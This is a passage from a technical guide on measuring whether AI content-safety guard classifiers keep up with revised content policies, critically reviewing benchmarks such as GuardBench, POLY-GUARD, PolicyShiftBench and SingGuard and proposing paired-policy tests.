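Cases written from a clause can't reveal a hazard that no clause mentions. To find such hazards, Ghosh and colleagues gave their annotators 12 named categories of unsafe content and one called "Other". Annotators who chose "Other" either picked from a list of possible further hazards or described the hazard in their own words, and they explained their choice. The researchers later sorted the answers into nine more categories:

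- Illegal activity
- Immoral or unethical content
- Unauthorised advice
- Politics, misinformation and conspiracy theories
- Fraud and deception
- Copyright, trademarks and plagiarism
- High-risk government decision-making
- Malware
- Manipulation

Malware and fraud are serious hazards that the 12 named categories did not cover explicitly. But the annotators may not have discovered all nine new categories themselves, because they had seen suggestions. "Immoral or unethical" is too vague to enforce without further rules. Ghosh and colleagues describe the new categories as sparse, so the dataset may contain too few examples to test some of them properly.

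It's not clear that naming these hazards made their classifier better at detecting unsafe content. With the nine names added to its prompt, the average F1 across four tests rose from 0.787 to 0.803. But after the researchers added examples of refusals to the training data, the version with the longer list scored slightly lower than the one without it (0.808 against 0.813).

An evaluator can use the same method on a random sample of the product's traffic, with one change. Ghosh and colleagues counted items marked "Other" as unsafe, but in a paired test set, an item that neither policy prohibits is safe under both, even if an annotator thinks it is harmful. The annotator should therefore assign the two reference labels first, then separately record whether the item seems harmful in a way the policies do not mention. This second answer should not change the labels, because the classifier would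 then be marked wrong for allowing content that neither policy prohibits.

Annotators also need a way to mark items they are unsure about. In AEGIS2.0, they could label ambiguous items "Needs Caution", which was the majority label for 3,840 of the 29,048 human-labelled items. Without that option, annotators might have put some of these items under "Other", making new hazards look more common than they were.

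Someone then has to group the free-text answers, since one person may write "crypto scam" and another "fake investment" for the same hazard. Several people should read each item, as in AEGIS2.0, because a hazard that two or three of them describe independently is a better candidate for a new rule than one that a single person mentions. Policy staff can then decide whether to prohibit it.

A random sample may contain fewer new hazards than Ghosh and colleagues found, because they chose sources of potentially harmful prompts, including known attempts to bypass safety rules. The evaluator can look for items likely to contain new hazards with a topic model, which groups texts by subject. Ghosh and colleagues used one to compare AEGIS2.0 with WildGuardMix and found subjects that were common in one dataset and scarce in the other. Comparing recent traffic with the existing test set would show which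 subjects the test set lacks. Most of these subjects will be harmless, but annotators can read a sample from each to check for new hazards.

ProGuard automates part of this work by proposing a name when it classifies an unsafe item as fitting no listed category. Yu and colleagues scored these names from 0 to 100 by their similarity to the names of the categories they had removed. On AEGIS2.0, the larger version of ProGuard averaged 20, Gemini 2.5 Flash 16 and GPT-4o-mini less than 1. Names below a similarity threshold score zero, so a low average may hide some good suggestions. But people had already named the hazards in the removed categories, and describing a hazard that nobody has named may be harder for a model.

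## What public benchmarks such as GuardBench can and cannot show

Public benchmarks come with thousands of labelled items and often with published scores for other classifiers, so they appeal to an evaluator with no budget for labelling. But each item usually has only one label, which follows the benchmark's definition of harm and may match neither the old policy nor the new one. A low score is therefore weak evidence that the classifier has fallen behind the new policy.

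### What GuardBench measures

*GuardBench* (Bassani and Sanchez, 2024), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, combines 40 datasets into one test for guard classifiers. Bassani and Sanchez chose 35 from more than 100 existing datasets, excluding those labelled by automated tools. They added a set of AI-written answers to unsafe requests, and machine translations of about 31,000 English prompts into four languages. The paper compares 13 models, counting a general-purpose Mistral model twice because it ran once with each of two policies in its prompt.

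GuardBench gives each model one score per dataset, which is F1, or recall if the dataset contains only unsafe items. Bassani and Sanchez reduced every label to safe or unsafe because the datasets divide harm in different ways and some have no categories at all. They left results by category to future work. A few datasets deal with a single subject, such as cyberattacks, so their scores give some idea of how a model performs in one category, but 27 of the 40 cover several hazards at once.

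Nineteen of the datasets contain only unsafe items, so a classifier that flagged everything would have perfect recall on all of them. These datasets favour strict classifiers whatever the operator's policy is. NVIDIA researchers made two of the compared models by further training the first Llama Guard, one with a strict policy and one with a permissive policy. The strict version had higher recall on all 19 datasets. On OpenAI's moderation dataset, which also contains safe items, its F1 was lower than the permissive version's (0.658 against 0.756). If a company loosened its policy and compared its old classifier with a retrained one on the 19 unsafe-only datasets, the outdated classifier would probably score higher.

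In one experiment, Bassani and Sanchez replaced the policy in the Mistral model's prompt with one written for another classifier, MD-Judge. The model's recall rose from 0.300 to 0.875 on a set of 40 controversial instructions and fell from 0.810 to 0.574 on a set of 390 questions. But the two policies overlapped heavily in content and the reference labels stayed the same, so the experiment mostly measured the effect of wording. They did not ask the model to follow different rules, as an operator would after revising a policy.

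### Splitting the results by dataset

The first two versions of Llama Guard perform almost equally well on GuardBench's combined set of English prompts, but their scores differ more on the individual datasets.

| Test set | Measure | Llama Guard 1 | Llama Guard 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined English prompts | F1 | 0.816 | 0.828 |
| MITRE (cyberattacks) | Recall | 0.128 | 0.867 |
| SafeText (physical safety) | F1 | 0.143 | 0.579 |
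| ToxiGen (implicit hate) | F1 | 0.784 | 0.673 |
| ConvAbuse (hate in conversations) | F1 | 0.000 | 0.348 |

Llama Guard 2 scored higher than its predecessor on 23 of the 36 English datasets and lower on 13. It scored lower on five of the seven that Bassani and Sanchez list under hate. An operator whose revised policy was mainly about hate speech could easily have ended up with a worse classifier for that policy by upgrading, even though the combined score was slightly higher.

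F1 scores from different datasets are also hard to compare, because F1 depends on the share of items that are unsafe. In GuardBench, that share is 7% for Toxic Chat and 55% for BeaverTails. A classifier that caught 80% of unsafe items and wrongly flagged 5% of safe ones on both datasets would have an F1 of about 0.65 on Toxic Chat and 0.87 on BeaverTails.

Definitions of harm also differ. In DICES 350, a dataset of 350 conversations, half the items are unsafe, so a classifier that flagged everything would have an F1 of 0.667. The best of the 13 models scored 0.342. When every classifier scores this low, the dataset's definition of unsafe most likely differs from the one they learned.

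Llama Guard 1's score of zero on ConvAbuse is just as hard to interpret. The classifier caught none of the roughly 130 unsafe conversations, but it scored 0.942 on HateCheck, another hate dataset, so it had learned to recognise some hate. ConvAbuse may count things as unsafe that Llama Guard's policy did not, or the classifier may have handled the conversation format badly. An evaluator would have to read some of the missed conversations to find out.

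GuardBench results are easier to interpret when only one thing changes. The translated prompts keep the labels of the English originals, so any disagreement about policy is the same in every language. MD-Judge's F1 fell from 0.861 in English to between 0.664 and 0.721 in the other four languages. Language caused that fall, apart from any effect of errors in the machine translation. Native speakers checked about 100 prompts per language and rated the translations above four out of five on average. Without this comparison, an operator that expanded into Germany in the same month as it revised its policy might blame the whole drop in performance on the revision.

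### A benchmark built from written rules

*POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark, also called GuardSet-X, that starts from written policies, which brings it closer to what an evaluator needs. It draws on more than 150 documents, including platform rules, company codes of conduct, guidance for lawyers and the EU AI Act. A language model extracted over 1,000 rules from these documents and sorted them into more than 400 categories. Other models, chosen because they refuse less, then wrote items that break each rule.

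A model made the safe items by editing each unsafe one as little as possible until its purpose was harmless. The safe items therefore closely resemble the violations, and there are about as many of them. The labels are the weak point because they depend on how well the models followed their instructions. If a model was supposed to write a violation but wrote something harmless, the benchmark would penalise a classifier for correctly passing it.

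Kang and colleagues tested 19 guard classifiers, including five from the Llama Guard series. The table gives the average F1 for four of the subject areas.

| Source of the rules | Llama Guard 1 | Llama Guard 2 | Llama Guard 3 1B | Llama Guard 3 8B | Llama Guard 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 0.130 | 0.478 | 0.504 | 0.370 | 0.053 |
| Law | 0.118 | 0.622 | 0.481 | 0.442 | 0.566 |
| Code generation | 0.283 | 0.510 | 0.500 | 0.138 | 0.390 |
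| Cybersecurity | 0.619 | 0.880 | 0.518 | 0.816 | 0.835 |

On the EU AI Act, the second version of Llama Guard did much better than the first, but the fourth did worse than either. The Act's 27 categories include biometric identification in public spaces and social scoring, which none of the Llama Guard taxonomies names. Kang and colleagues also ran the classifiers with their default settings, so each applied its own policy. The scores therefore don't show that Llama Guard was out of date, became current and then fell out of date again. If an operator has never adopted the Act's rules as its content policy, these scores have no bearing on whether its classifier is out of date.

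With equal numbers of safe and unsafe items, the trivial baseline of flagging everything gives an F1 of 0.667. Only one of the 19 classifiers beat this baseline on the EU AI Act, by about a point.

### Scores by category

Kang and colleagues report an F1 score for each of 23 categories in Instagram's rules. They chose Instagram for their comparison of Llama Guard versions because Meta wrote both the platform's rules and the classifier's taxonomy.

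| Category | Llama Guard 1 | Llama Guard 2 | Llama Guard 3 8B | Llama Guard 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 23 | 0.294 | 0.485 | 0.575 | 0.605 |
| Hate speech | 0.769 | 0.620 | 0.777 | 0.734 |
| Cybersecurity | 0.472 | 0.818 | 0.812 | 0.797 |
| Misinformation | 0.045 | 0.427 | 0.673 | 0.692 |
| Platform abuse | 0.151 | 0.249 | 0.217 | 0.440 |

Few of Llama Guard 1's category scores were close to its average F1 of 0.294. It was good at hate speech but scored below 0.1 in seven other categories, with a low of 0.024. On a balanced set, an F1 of 0.024 means the classifier caught at most about 2.5% of the violations. An evaluator who saw only the average might conclude that the classifier was mediocre at everything and try lowering its threshold, which would do little to catch hazards it had never learned to detect.

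By the fourth version, every category scored at least 0.44. Later versions covered more of Instagram's risks, but they did not steadily improve on the common ones. The hate speech score peaked with Llama Guard 3 8B and fell by about four points in the next version, which might be noise. The drop from the first version to the second is larger, and GuardBench shows a similar drop with different items, so it is probably real. Neither benchmark can show whether Llama Guard 2 became worse at recognising hate or learned a narrower definition of it.

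### When F1 hides false positives

Llama Guard 2 had an F1 of 0.622 on legal rules, up from 0.118 for the first version, but it had not learned to tell permitted legal requests from prohibited ones. In all seven sets of legal requests that Kang and colleagues used, it flagged safe requests at least as often as unsafe ones. Across the sets, it flagged 78% to 91% of the unsafe requests and 87% to 100% of the safe ones. Perhaps it treated nearly any request about legal work as specialised advice, a category the first version lacked.

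In another example, Llama Guard 3 8B and Google's ShieldGemma 2B both had an F1 of 0.67 on a test set about exploiting software vulnerabilities. ShieldGemma flagged every item, while Llama Guard caught 52% of the unsafe items and wrongly flagged 4.5% of the safe ones.

Llama Guard 3 1B has the strangest results. Its average F1 stays between 0.46 and 0.52 in every subject area, from streaming platforms to European data protection law. Real classifiers are better at some subjects than others, so scores this even are suspicious. The separate rates explain them:

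| Requests about | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Biased code | 46.2% | 46.6% |
| Insecure code | 45.8% | 45.5% |
| Cyberattack techniques | 44.8% | 44.9% |
| Malware | 45.8% | 45.6% |

The classifier flagged safe and unsafe items equally often, so its verdicts on these sets give almost no information about which items are unsafe. A classifier that flags a random share *p* of a balanced set has a recall of *p* and a precision of one half, which gives an F1 of *p* ÷ (*p* + 0.5). When *p* is 0.46, F1 is 0.48, the score that Kang and colleagues report for biased code.

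The smaller model had an average F1 of 0.485 and the 8B model 0.423, which has been cited as evidence that smaller classifiers can beat larger ones. But tossing a coin for each item would have given an F1 of 0.5, higher than both. On biased code, the 8B model caught 12% of the violations and wrongly flagged 0.2% of the safe items, so an operator could trust its flags even though it missed most violations.

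Either the 1B model or the test could be at fault. A wrong prompt template, or a program that misreads the model's output, could produce the same pattern. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025), another comparison of guard classifiers, found that the 1B model flagged 58% of harmful prompts and 36% of harmless ones, which is poor but clearly better than chance. An evaluator who gets near-random results should first try a few items with obvious answers.

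The published tables may contain mistakes as well. In Kang and colleagues' results for cybersecurity requests, each of the 19 classifiers has the same figures for phishing as for misuse of code interpreters, to the third decimal place. The two sets have different content and very different sizes (1,462 items and 302), so somebody probably copied one set of figures into both places. An operator that wanted to check Llama Guard's code interpreter category would have to rerun that set.

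### Fourteen models and eight categories

A newer comparison, *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026), does report results by hazard category. It tested 14 open models on 79,331 items from four public datasets. The table gives the average recall across all 14 models, alongside recall for Alibaba's Qwen Guard, which had the highest overall recall, and for Llama Guard 4.

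| Category | Average of 14 | Qwen Guard | Llama Guard 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 78% | 98% | 82% |
| Violence | 71% | 98% | 81% |
| Hate speech | 62% | 89% | 33% |
| Sexual content | 59% | 89% | 30% |
| Health misinformation | 57% | 82% | 57% |
| Harassment | 54% | 78% | 19% |
| Profanity | 51% | 76% | 12% |
| Threats | 43% | 73% | 21% |

Llama Guard 4 caught only 33% of the unsafe items overall, and Harsh and colleagues describe models with such low recall as dangerously conservative. But Llama Guard 4's taxonomy has no category for profanity or harassment, so the model is following its policy when it passes a swear word. The same 12% would be a serious failure for a children's product that prohibits swearing but acceptable for a product that allows it.

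Differences in recall between categories may also reflect differences between datasets. All 173 items about suicide and self-harm come from BeaverTails, which has human labels. Most of the profanity and threats come from RealToxicityPrompts, where the label depends on a score from Perspective API. Lower recall on threats than on suicide could therefore mean that threats are harder to detect, or that the automated labels match the classifiers' policies less well. Llama Guard 4's recall was 22% on RealToxicityPrompts, 63% on BeaverTails, and over 90% on each of the other two datasets.

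RealToxicityPrompts makes up 85% of Harsh and colleagues' benchmark and supplies every safe item. Bassani and Sanchez left this dataset out of GuardBench because of its automated labels. Harsh and colleagues labeled each item by averaging the scores of a prompt and its continuation, but they state that they evaluated only prompts. If the classifiers were not given the continuations, some items may count as unsafe because of text that was missing from the input.

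An item from this source counts as unsafe if its toxicity score is above 0.5. Harsh and colleagues also tried other cut-offs, and the results happen to show how a policy change affects an unchanged classifier's scores. Lowering the cut-off to 0.3 makes the definition of harm stricter, and 91% of the whole benchmark becomes unsafe. Raising it to 0.7 makes only 24% unsafe. Qwen Guard's verdicts stay the same, but its precision falls from 97% under the strictest definition to 34% under the loosest, while Llama Guard 4's recall rises from 25% to 50%.

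The ranking of the top models hardly changes with the cut-off, which Harsh and colleagues take as a sign that their conclusions are robust. This is reassuring for someone choosing between classifiers, but it matters less for someone measuring staleness, who needs to know how many of one classifier's verdicts are wrong under a particular policy.

How an evaluator interprets a classifier's output can change the result just as much. Qwen Guard labels content as safe, unsafe or controversial, and Harsh and colleagues counted "controversial" as unsafe. If they had counted it as safe, Qwen Guard's recall would have been 47% instead of 84%, and it would have ranked tenth instead of first. The lower figure is the relevant one for an operator that lets controversial items through.

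### When a classifier has seen the test

Another weakness of public benchmarks is that developers can train on them, sometimes openly and legitimately. MD-Judge's developers used the training portions of Toxic Chat and BeaverTails, and Bassani and Sanchez flag its scores on those two datasets for that reason. Its F1 on BeaverTails was 0.887, while the best model without that training reached 0.778. Some of that lead probably comes from having learned BeaverTails' labeling criteria. After a policy revision, such a classifier could still score very well on BeaverTails while misclassifying content under the operator's new rules.

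Contamination, where the test items or close copies of them were in the training data, is a more serious problem. Young suspected it after testing guard classifiers on 1,300 prompts from public sources and 145 new ones. The accuracy of Qwen3Guard-8B, the best model overall, fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. Young acknowledges that the study can't prove contamination, and the new prompts were also a different and deliberately harder kind of test.

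The two sets also have different proportions of harmful prompts. The public set has about 800 harmful prompts and 500 harmless ones, while the new set has 135 and 10. A classifier that passes nearly everything will therefore have lower accuracy on the new set even if nothing about the prompts is unfamiliar. Llama Guard 3 8B's accuracy fell 26 points, from 51.1% to 24.8%, but Young's totals imply that it caught about 22% of the harmful public prompts and between 19% and 27% of the harmful new ones, so the share it caught hardly fell. The same calculation for Qwen3Guard-8B gives a drop from about 90% to roughly a third, so it was worse at detecting the harmful new prompts, whatever the cause.

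An evaluator usually can't find out what a classifier saw in training. As a precaution, they can write some new items for each clause and compare the classifier's results on them with its results on public items for the same clause. The two sets should be similar in difficulty and have the same mix of safe and unsafe items, or the comparison will have the flaw just described.

### Using a benchmark in a staleness evaluation

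A benchmark can still save a good deal of work, provided the evaluator treats it as a supply of test items and ignores the published ranking. The procedure builds on the clause-by-clause table described earlier:

1. Find the benchmark's own definition of each category, and the labelling instructions if they exist. Match each category to a clause of the current policy.
2. Discard categories that match no clause. If a category matches only partly, relabel its items under the old and the new policy.
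3. Relabel a random sample from the categories that seem to match, in case only the names agree.
4. Run the classifier with the operator's own prompt template, threshold and treatment of unusual labels such as "controversial".
5. Report recall and the false-positive rate separately for each dataset and category, with the number of items. Compare them with a classifier that flags everything and one that flags at random.

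Suppose a company uses Llama Guard 4 and has just prohibited harassment. It has always prohibited threats and the encouragement of suicide, and it allows swearing. The table shows the procedure applied to four of the categories from Harsh and colleagues.

| Benchmark category | Llama Guard 4's recall | Clause in the company's policy | What to do with the items | What the score might mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
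| Profanity | 12% | None | Discard | The classifier is right to pass most of them |
| Harassment | 19% | New | Relabel under both policies | Possibly staleness |
| Threats | 21% | Unchanged | Relabel a sample | An old weakness, or bad labels |
| Suicide and self-harm | 82% | Unchanged | Relabel a sample | The classifier mostly works here |

Three of these scores are very low, but only the harassment score could be a sign of staleness. Even that score is only a reason to investigate further, because the category may also contain hate speech that the old policy already prohibited and mild insults that the new clause still allows. The classifier's recall on the newly prohibited items alone could be well above or below 19%.

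The benchmark's safe items all have low toxicity scores, so few of them are likely to resemble harassment closely. The evaluator has to separately write safe items that do, such as a question about how to report a bully.

The score for threats is worth investigating even though it is unrelated to the revision. If the company's staff read 50 of the missed items and agree that most are real threats, the classifier has been failing to enforce an existing rule, and retraining it only on the new harassment clause would not fix that.

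## Testing whether a classifier follows a revised policy given in its prompt

Some guard classifiers read the policy along with each item, so an operator can replace the policy text after a revision without retraining the classifier. However, the classifier may keep applying the rules used to label its training examples, whatever policy the prompt contains. Ant Group's SingGuard Team explains in *SingGuard* (2026) that guard models often learn to map surface features of the content directly to fixed labels, so a new policy in the prompt does not guarantee new judgments.

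A classifier that does not follow the revised policy in its prompt is as outdated as one with a fixed taxonomy, but the problem is harder to notice because anyone who inspects the prompt will see the current policy.

### Changing one clause

The basic test gives the classifier the same item twice and changes one clause of the policy in between. Suppose the item contains detailed lock-picking instructions. The first policy prohibits them, and the second is identical except that this clause is missing. There are four possible outcomes:

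| Verdict with the clause | Verdict without it | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | Safe | The classifier follows the clause |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | It ignores the removal |
| Safe | Safe | It does not enforce the clause |
| Safe | Unsafe | It reacts to something else, or the verdict is unstable |

Only the first outcome is correct. Before running the test, the evaluator should check that no other clause covers the item. If the policy also prohibits helping burglars, "unsafe" might be the right answer both times. The policy should also say that anything it does not prohibit is safe, or the classifier could reasonably treat the list as a set of examples.

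One GuardBench experiment replaced the policy in a Mistral model's prompt but kept the same reference labels, so it did not test whether the model followed the new policy.

### The clause-removal probe

*LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) ran this test on three text models. For each unsafe item, it removed only the rules that the item broke from the list, so the correct verdict became "safe". Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, changed its verdict to "safe" in 64% of cases. Its "thinking" version, which reasons in writing before it answers, did so in 82%. DynaGuard-8B, a guard classifier built to follow operator-written policies, did so in only 36%.

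DynaGuard-8B, the specialised model, therefore did worst at the task it was built for. Li and colleagues conclude that its training weakened an ability that general models keep. That may be right, but DynaGuard-8B is twice the size of the other two models, and they did not compare it with the same model before its specialised training.

With the whole policy removed, all three models let nearly everything through, and their F1 fell below 6%. DynaGuard-8B therefore depends on having some policy in its prompt, even though it often fails to react when a single rule is removed. An evaluator who tested it only by deleting the entire policy would wrongly conclude that it follows the text closely.

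The removal rate is meaningful only for violations that the classifier originally flagged. If the rate also included violations the classifier had already missed, a classifier that passed everything would score 100%. Li and colleagues define the rate as the share of unsafe items whose verdict correctly flips, but they do not say how they treated earlier misses. This could matter for Qwen3-4B, which had an F1 of only 26.9% with the full policy, compared with 56.6% for DynaGuard-8B.

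LPG-4B's developers do not report a removal rate for their own classifier, but they tested it on a modified version of DynaBench, a public set in which each item comes with an average of about 14 rules. They shuffled the rules for half the items and removed the violated rules for 30% of the unsafe items. DynaGuard-4B's accuracy fell from 71.8% on the original set to 59.5% on the modified one, while LPG-4B's fell from 73.9% to 72.2%. LPG-4B had an advantage because its developers had trained it on shuffled rule lists.

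### Scoring both sides of a flip

A removal test shows whether a classifier stops flagging an item when it should, but not whether it would start flagging one when it should. PolicyShiftBench, the image benchmark introduced in *PolicyShiftGuard*, has a score that requires both. It pairs 265 images with 28 policies, such as one for medical education and a stricter one for families, so that almost every image is allowed under some policies and blocked under others.

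The researchers call their measure the Policy Shift Score; "pair score" is used here for short. The calculation has four steps:

1. Group the test items that share an image and a risk category.
2. In each group, list every pair of items with different reference labels.
3. Count a pair as correct only if the classifier is right on both items.
4. Calculate the share of correct pairs in each group, then average over the groups.

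A quicker calculation gives the same result. Suppose *m* of the policies block an image and *n* allow it, and the classifier is right under *b* of the policies that block it and *p* of those that allow it. The group's score is then (*b* × *p*) ÷ (*m* × *n*). If three policies block the image and two allow it, and the classifier is right under two of the three and one of the two, it scores 2 ÷ 6, or 33%, although its accuracy is 60%.

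A classifier that gives an image the same verdict under every policy scores zero, because *b* or *p* is zero. One that chooses between the two verdicts at random for each item, with equal probability, would score 25% on average. The table gives some of the results, in per cent, averaged over the benchmark's two halves.

| Model | Type | F1 | Pair score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | Guard classifier | 19.6 | 1.6 |
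| GuardReasoner-VL-3B | Guard classifier | 59.2 | 3.2 |
| ShieldGemma 2 | Guard classifier | 36.1 | 4.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | General model | 49.4 | 27.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | General model | 57.8 | 45.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | General model | 70.6 | 50.6 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | The researchers' own | 76.9 | 72.1 |

GuardReasoner-VL-3B has a higher F1 than GPT-5.4, but its pair score is close to zero. This is much worse than random guessing because the model nearly always gives an image the same verdict, whatever the policy. Anyone choosing between these two models by F1 would pick the one that hardly responds to a policy revision.

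Half the benchmark uses policies that the researchers kept out of PolicyShiftGuard's training. One, for a service that checks identities, blocks every image that does not show an identity document or bank card, so a holiday photo is a violation. On privacy items in this half, Qwen2.5-VL-7B was right less than 5% of the time, presumably because holiday photos look harmless.

New policies were also harder for the researchers' own models. PolicyShiftGuard-7B had an F1 of 86.8% on familiar kinds of policy and 67.0% on new ones, while the smaller 3B version fell from 85.6% to 47.8%. Good results on revisions a developer has already used are therefore weak evidence that a classifier will follow the next one.

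Three AI models described each image, and a program produced the labels by applying the policy's rules to the majority description. People who judged the same items without seeing the labels agreed with 88% to 90% of them. If their errors were independent, they would have a pair score of about 79%, so PolicyShiftGuard-7B's 72.1% may be close to the highest score that these labels allow. Each prompt also contains seven policies, one per risk category, and the definition of a pair does not require the other six to stay the same, so a verdict might change because of one of those.

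An evaluator with a paired test set can calculate a simpler version for text. The classifier runs on each flipped item twice, once with the old policy in the prompt and once with the new one. The score is the share of flipped items that the classifier gets right both times. It is best to report the score separately for newly prohibited and newly permitted items.

### Added and removed restrictions

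A classifier may follow new prohibitions but ignore exemptions, or the reverse. *SingGuard* also introduces SingGuard-Bench, whose dynamic-rule part can distinguish these two failures. That part has 2,000 items, 500 for each of four situations, and every prompt also includes some rules that do not apply. The table shows how three hypothetical classifiers would perform.

| Situation | Correct verdict | Keeps its training verdicts | Obeys additions only | Obeys removals only |
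|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old rule removed, but a new rule covers the item | Unsafe | Right | Right | Wrong |
| Safe before, and no new rule applies | Safe | Right | Right | Right |
| Old rule removed, and no new rule applies | Safe | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| Safe before, but a new rule covers the item | Unsafe | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| Accuracy | | 50% | 75% | 50% |

The first classifier ignores the prompt and still gets half the items right. The second is 75% accurate, but it always keeps enforcing restrictions after they are removed, so if a company relaxed a rule, the classifier would go on blocking everything the rule used to cover.

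In its slow mode, which checks the rules one by one before answering, SingGuard averaged 74.15% accuracy under changed policies, compared with 64.65% for the general model Qwen3-VL-8B. The team that ran the evaluation also built SingGuard, and the test covers images as well as text. The gain is real progress on this test, but the imaginary classifier that ignores every removal would also average about 75%. Operators should therefore look at the results for removed rules alone before loosening a policy, and at those for added rules before tightening one.

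### Training at one strictness level and testing at five

SafeEditBench, from *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, shows how training under one policy affects verdicts under others. Annotators labelled the same images under five policies, from L1, which allows everything in the set, to L5, which prohibits even a kiss. L3 and L4 are close to mainstream norms. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B under a single policy, then tested it with each of the five policies in its prompt. The table gives F1 in per cent, except in the L1 column, which gives accuracy because no image is unsafe under L1.

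| Training | L1 | L2 | L3 | L4 | L5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 47.5 | 20.6 | 37.4 | 70.9 | 70.3 |
| Labelled examples, L1 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Labelled examples, L4 | 62.7 | 14.6 | 41.0 | 73.7 | 58.4 |
| Labelled examples, L5 | 40.7 | 19.2 | 41.0 | 73.0 | 84.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, L1 | 50.0 | 20.6 | 35.0 | 71.0 | 65.7 |
| Reinforcement learning, L5 | 42.4 | 18.4 | 37.8 | 71.6 | 72.9 |

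In the L1 result, the model learned to answer "safe" to everything because every L1 label is "safe". A company is unlikely to train a classifier on data with only one label.

The L4 row is closer to a real revision. Training under this fairly conventional policy raised F1 by about 3 points at L4 but lowered it by 12 at the stricter L5, even though the prompt contained the L5 policy. A company that trained a classifier on mainstream rules and then tightened them might see a similar result.

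The evidence that training on L5 hurts performance at L1 and L2 is weaker. The researchers describe severe drops, but the table shows scores only 7 points below the untrained model at L1 and 1 point below it at L2. The L1 percentages are consistent with a test set of 118 images, so a 7-point drop would be eight images. Reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers instead of having the model imitate examples, changed the scores less in both directions.

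The scores in different columns are hard to compare because the share of unsafe images rises with strictness. At L5, 59% of the images are unsafe, so a classifier that flagged every image would have an F1 of 74%, slightly higher than the untrained model's.

L1 is still useful as a quick check because it permits everything, so every flag is an error. The guard classifier QwenGuard-7B passed only 16% of the images at L1, so it was evidently applying some other policy. Llama Guard passed all of them, but this is weak evidence that it followed the L1 policy, because it also caught no unsafe images at L2, L3 or L5. It did catch some at L4, where its F1 was 42%.

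The best version the researchers tried of their own classifier, SafeGuard-VL, scored 49.4% overall on this test, slightly above the 48.7% for the model they started from. When the PolicyShiftGuard researchers tested a version of SafeGuard-VL on their benchmark, it had a pair score of 4.0%.

### Rewording the policy without changing its meaning

All these tests assume that a verdict changes because the policy's meaning changed. But editing a clause also changes the wording, the prompt's length and the position of the other clauses. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) measured how often such changes alone alter verdicts.

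The researchers tested general-purpose models that judge whether an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with software tools, acted safely. They rewrote the judging policy in three ways: by changing the sentence structure, by substituting words with the same force, and by moving exceptions to the front. They used a rewrite only if all three annotators agreed that it kept the original's force, scope, exceptions, burden of proof, default verdict and risk threshold.

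The models sometimes gave different verdicts on the same prompt, so Weng and colleagues ran the identical prompt three times and measured how often two runs disagreed. They subtracted this rate from the share of verdicts that changed after a rewrite. For comparison, they also replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, which should change many verdicts. All figures are percentages.

| Judge | Changes on rerun | Extra changes, all rewrites | Extra changes, moved exceptions | Changes, strict to lenient |
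|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8 | 1.1 | 2.7 | 61.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7 | 3.6 | 6.4 | 32.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0 | 3.5 | 9.1 | 70.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1 | 7.6 | 6.6 | 35.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3 | −0.8 | −0.8 | 59.0 |

Switching to a lenient policy changed at least four times as many verdicts as rewording did, and almost all of those verdicts went from unsafe to safe, as they should. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model tested, showed no extra changes. These figures do not really support Weng and colleagues' conclusion that most of these judges react about as strongly to cosmetic changes as to real ones.

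The effect is still large enough to spoil a measurement of staleness, because most revisions are much smaller than a switch from strict to lenient. In the worked example earlier, the revision changed the labels of 4% of traffic. If the new wording also altered 3.6% of the verdicts on the other 96%, another 3.5% of traffic would get a different verdict. Nearly half of the changed verdicts could then be unrelated to the revision, even if the classifier made every change the revision required.

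When the researchers added irrelevant details to the policy, such as version numbers and notes about a review committee, between 2.5% and 10.5% of verdicts also changed, mostly from safe to unsafe. Some of these verdicts would probably have changed on a rerun with the same policy. But a revised policy often has a new version number and date, so the evaluator should leave these out of both versions or keep them the same.

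The study did not test guard classifiers, so these rates do not transfer directly to them. The rates may not transfer between policies either, because GPT-5.4-mini was affected least of the four smaller judges under the first policy and most under a second one. Li and colleagues ran a related control on guard classifiers, changing only the order of the rules. DynaGuard-8B's accuracy fell from 81.7% to 74.2%, while the thinking version of Qwen3-4B stayed at about 77%.

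The evaluator has to measure how rewording the prompt changes the results for the particular classifier and policy. In this invented example, the classifier is given the old policy and flags 200 items that the revised policy newly permits. The evaluator then runs those items again with four different prompts.

| Policy in the prompt | Verdicts that change to safe |
|---|---|
| Old policy, identical | 4 (2%) |
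| Old policy, reworded | 12 (6%) |
| Old policy, with an unrelated clause removed | 10 (5%) |
| New policy | 90 (45%) |

About 39 of the 45 percentage points come from the new meaning, since rewording alone accounts for about 6. Subtracting the 2% as well would count ordinary instability twice, because the 6% already includes it. If only 7% of the verdicts had changed under the new policy, there would be little reason to think the classifier was responding to the revision. The controls need to use the same items as the main test and count changes in the same direction, because borderline items are likely to be less stable than others.

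The evaluator also needs a fixed rule for handling output that their software cannot read. Gemini 3 Flash often returned malformed answers after a rewrite, and counting those as changed verdicts raises its extra changes from 7.6% to 26.6%.

### Tests that change the item instead of the rule

Some benchmarks test many written rules but never change the rule for a given item. In *BABELSAFE*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) built one from 17 regulatory sources, covering 13 language settings. They used GPT-5 to extract the rules from the original texts. For each rule, they generated requests that break it, then edited them as little as possible to make matching safe requests about the same dangerous subject.

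This test is the reverse of a clause-removal test, because the rule stays the same and the request changes. A classifier that is good at recognising harmful intent could separate the two requests without reading the rule.

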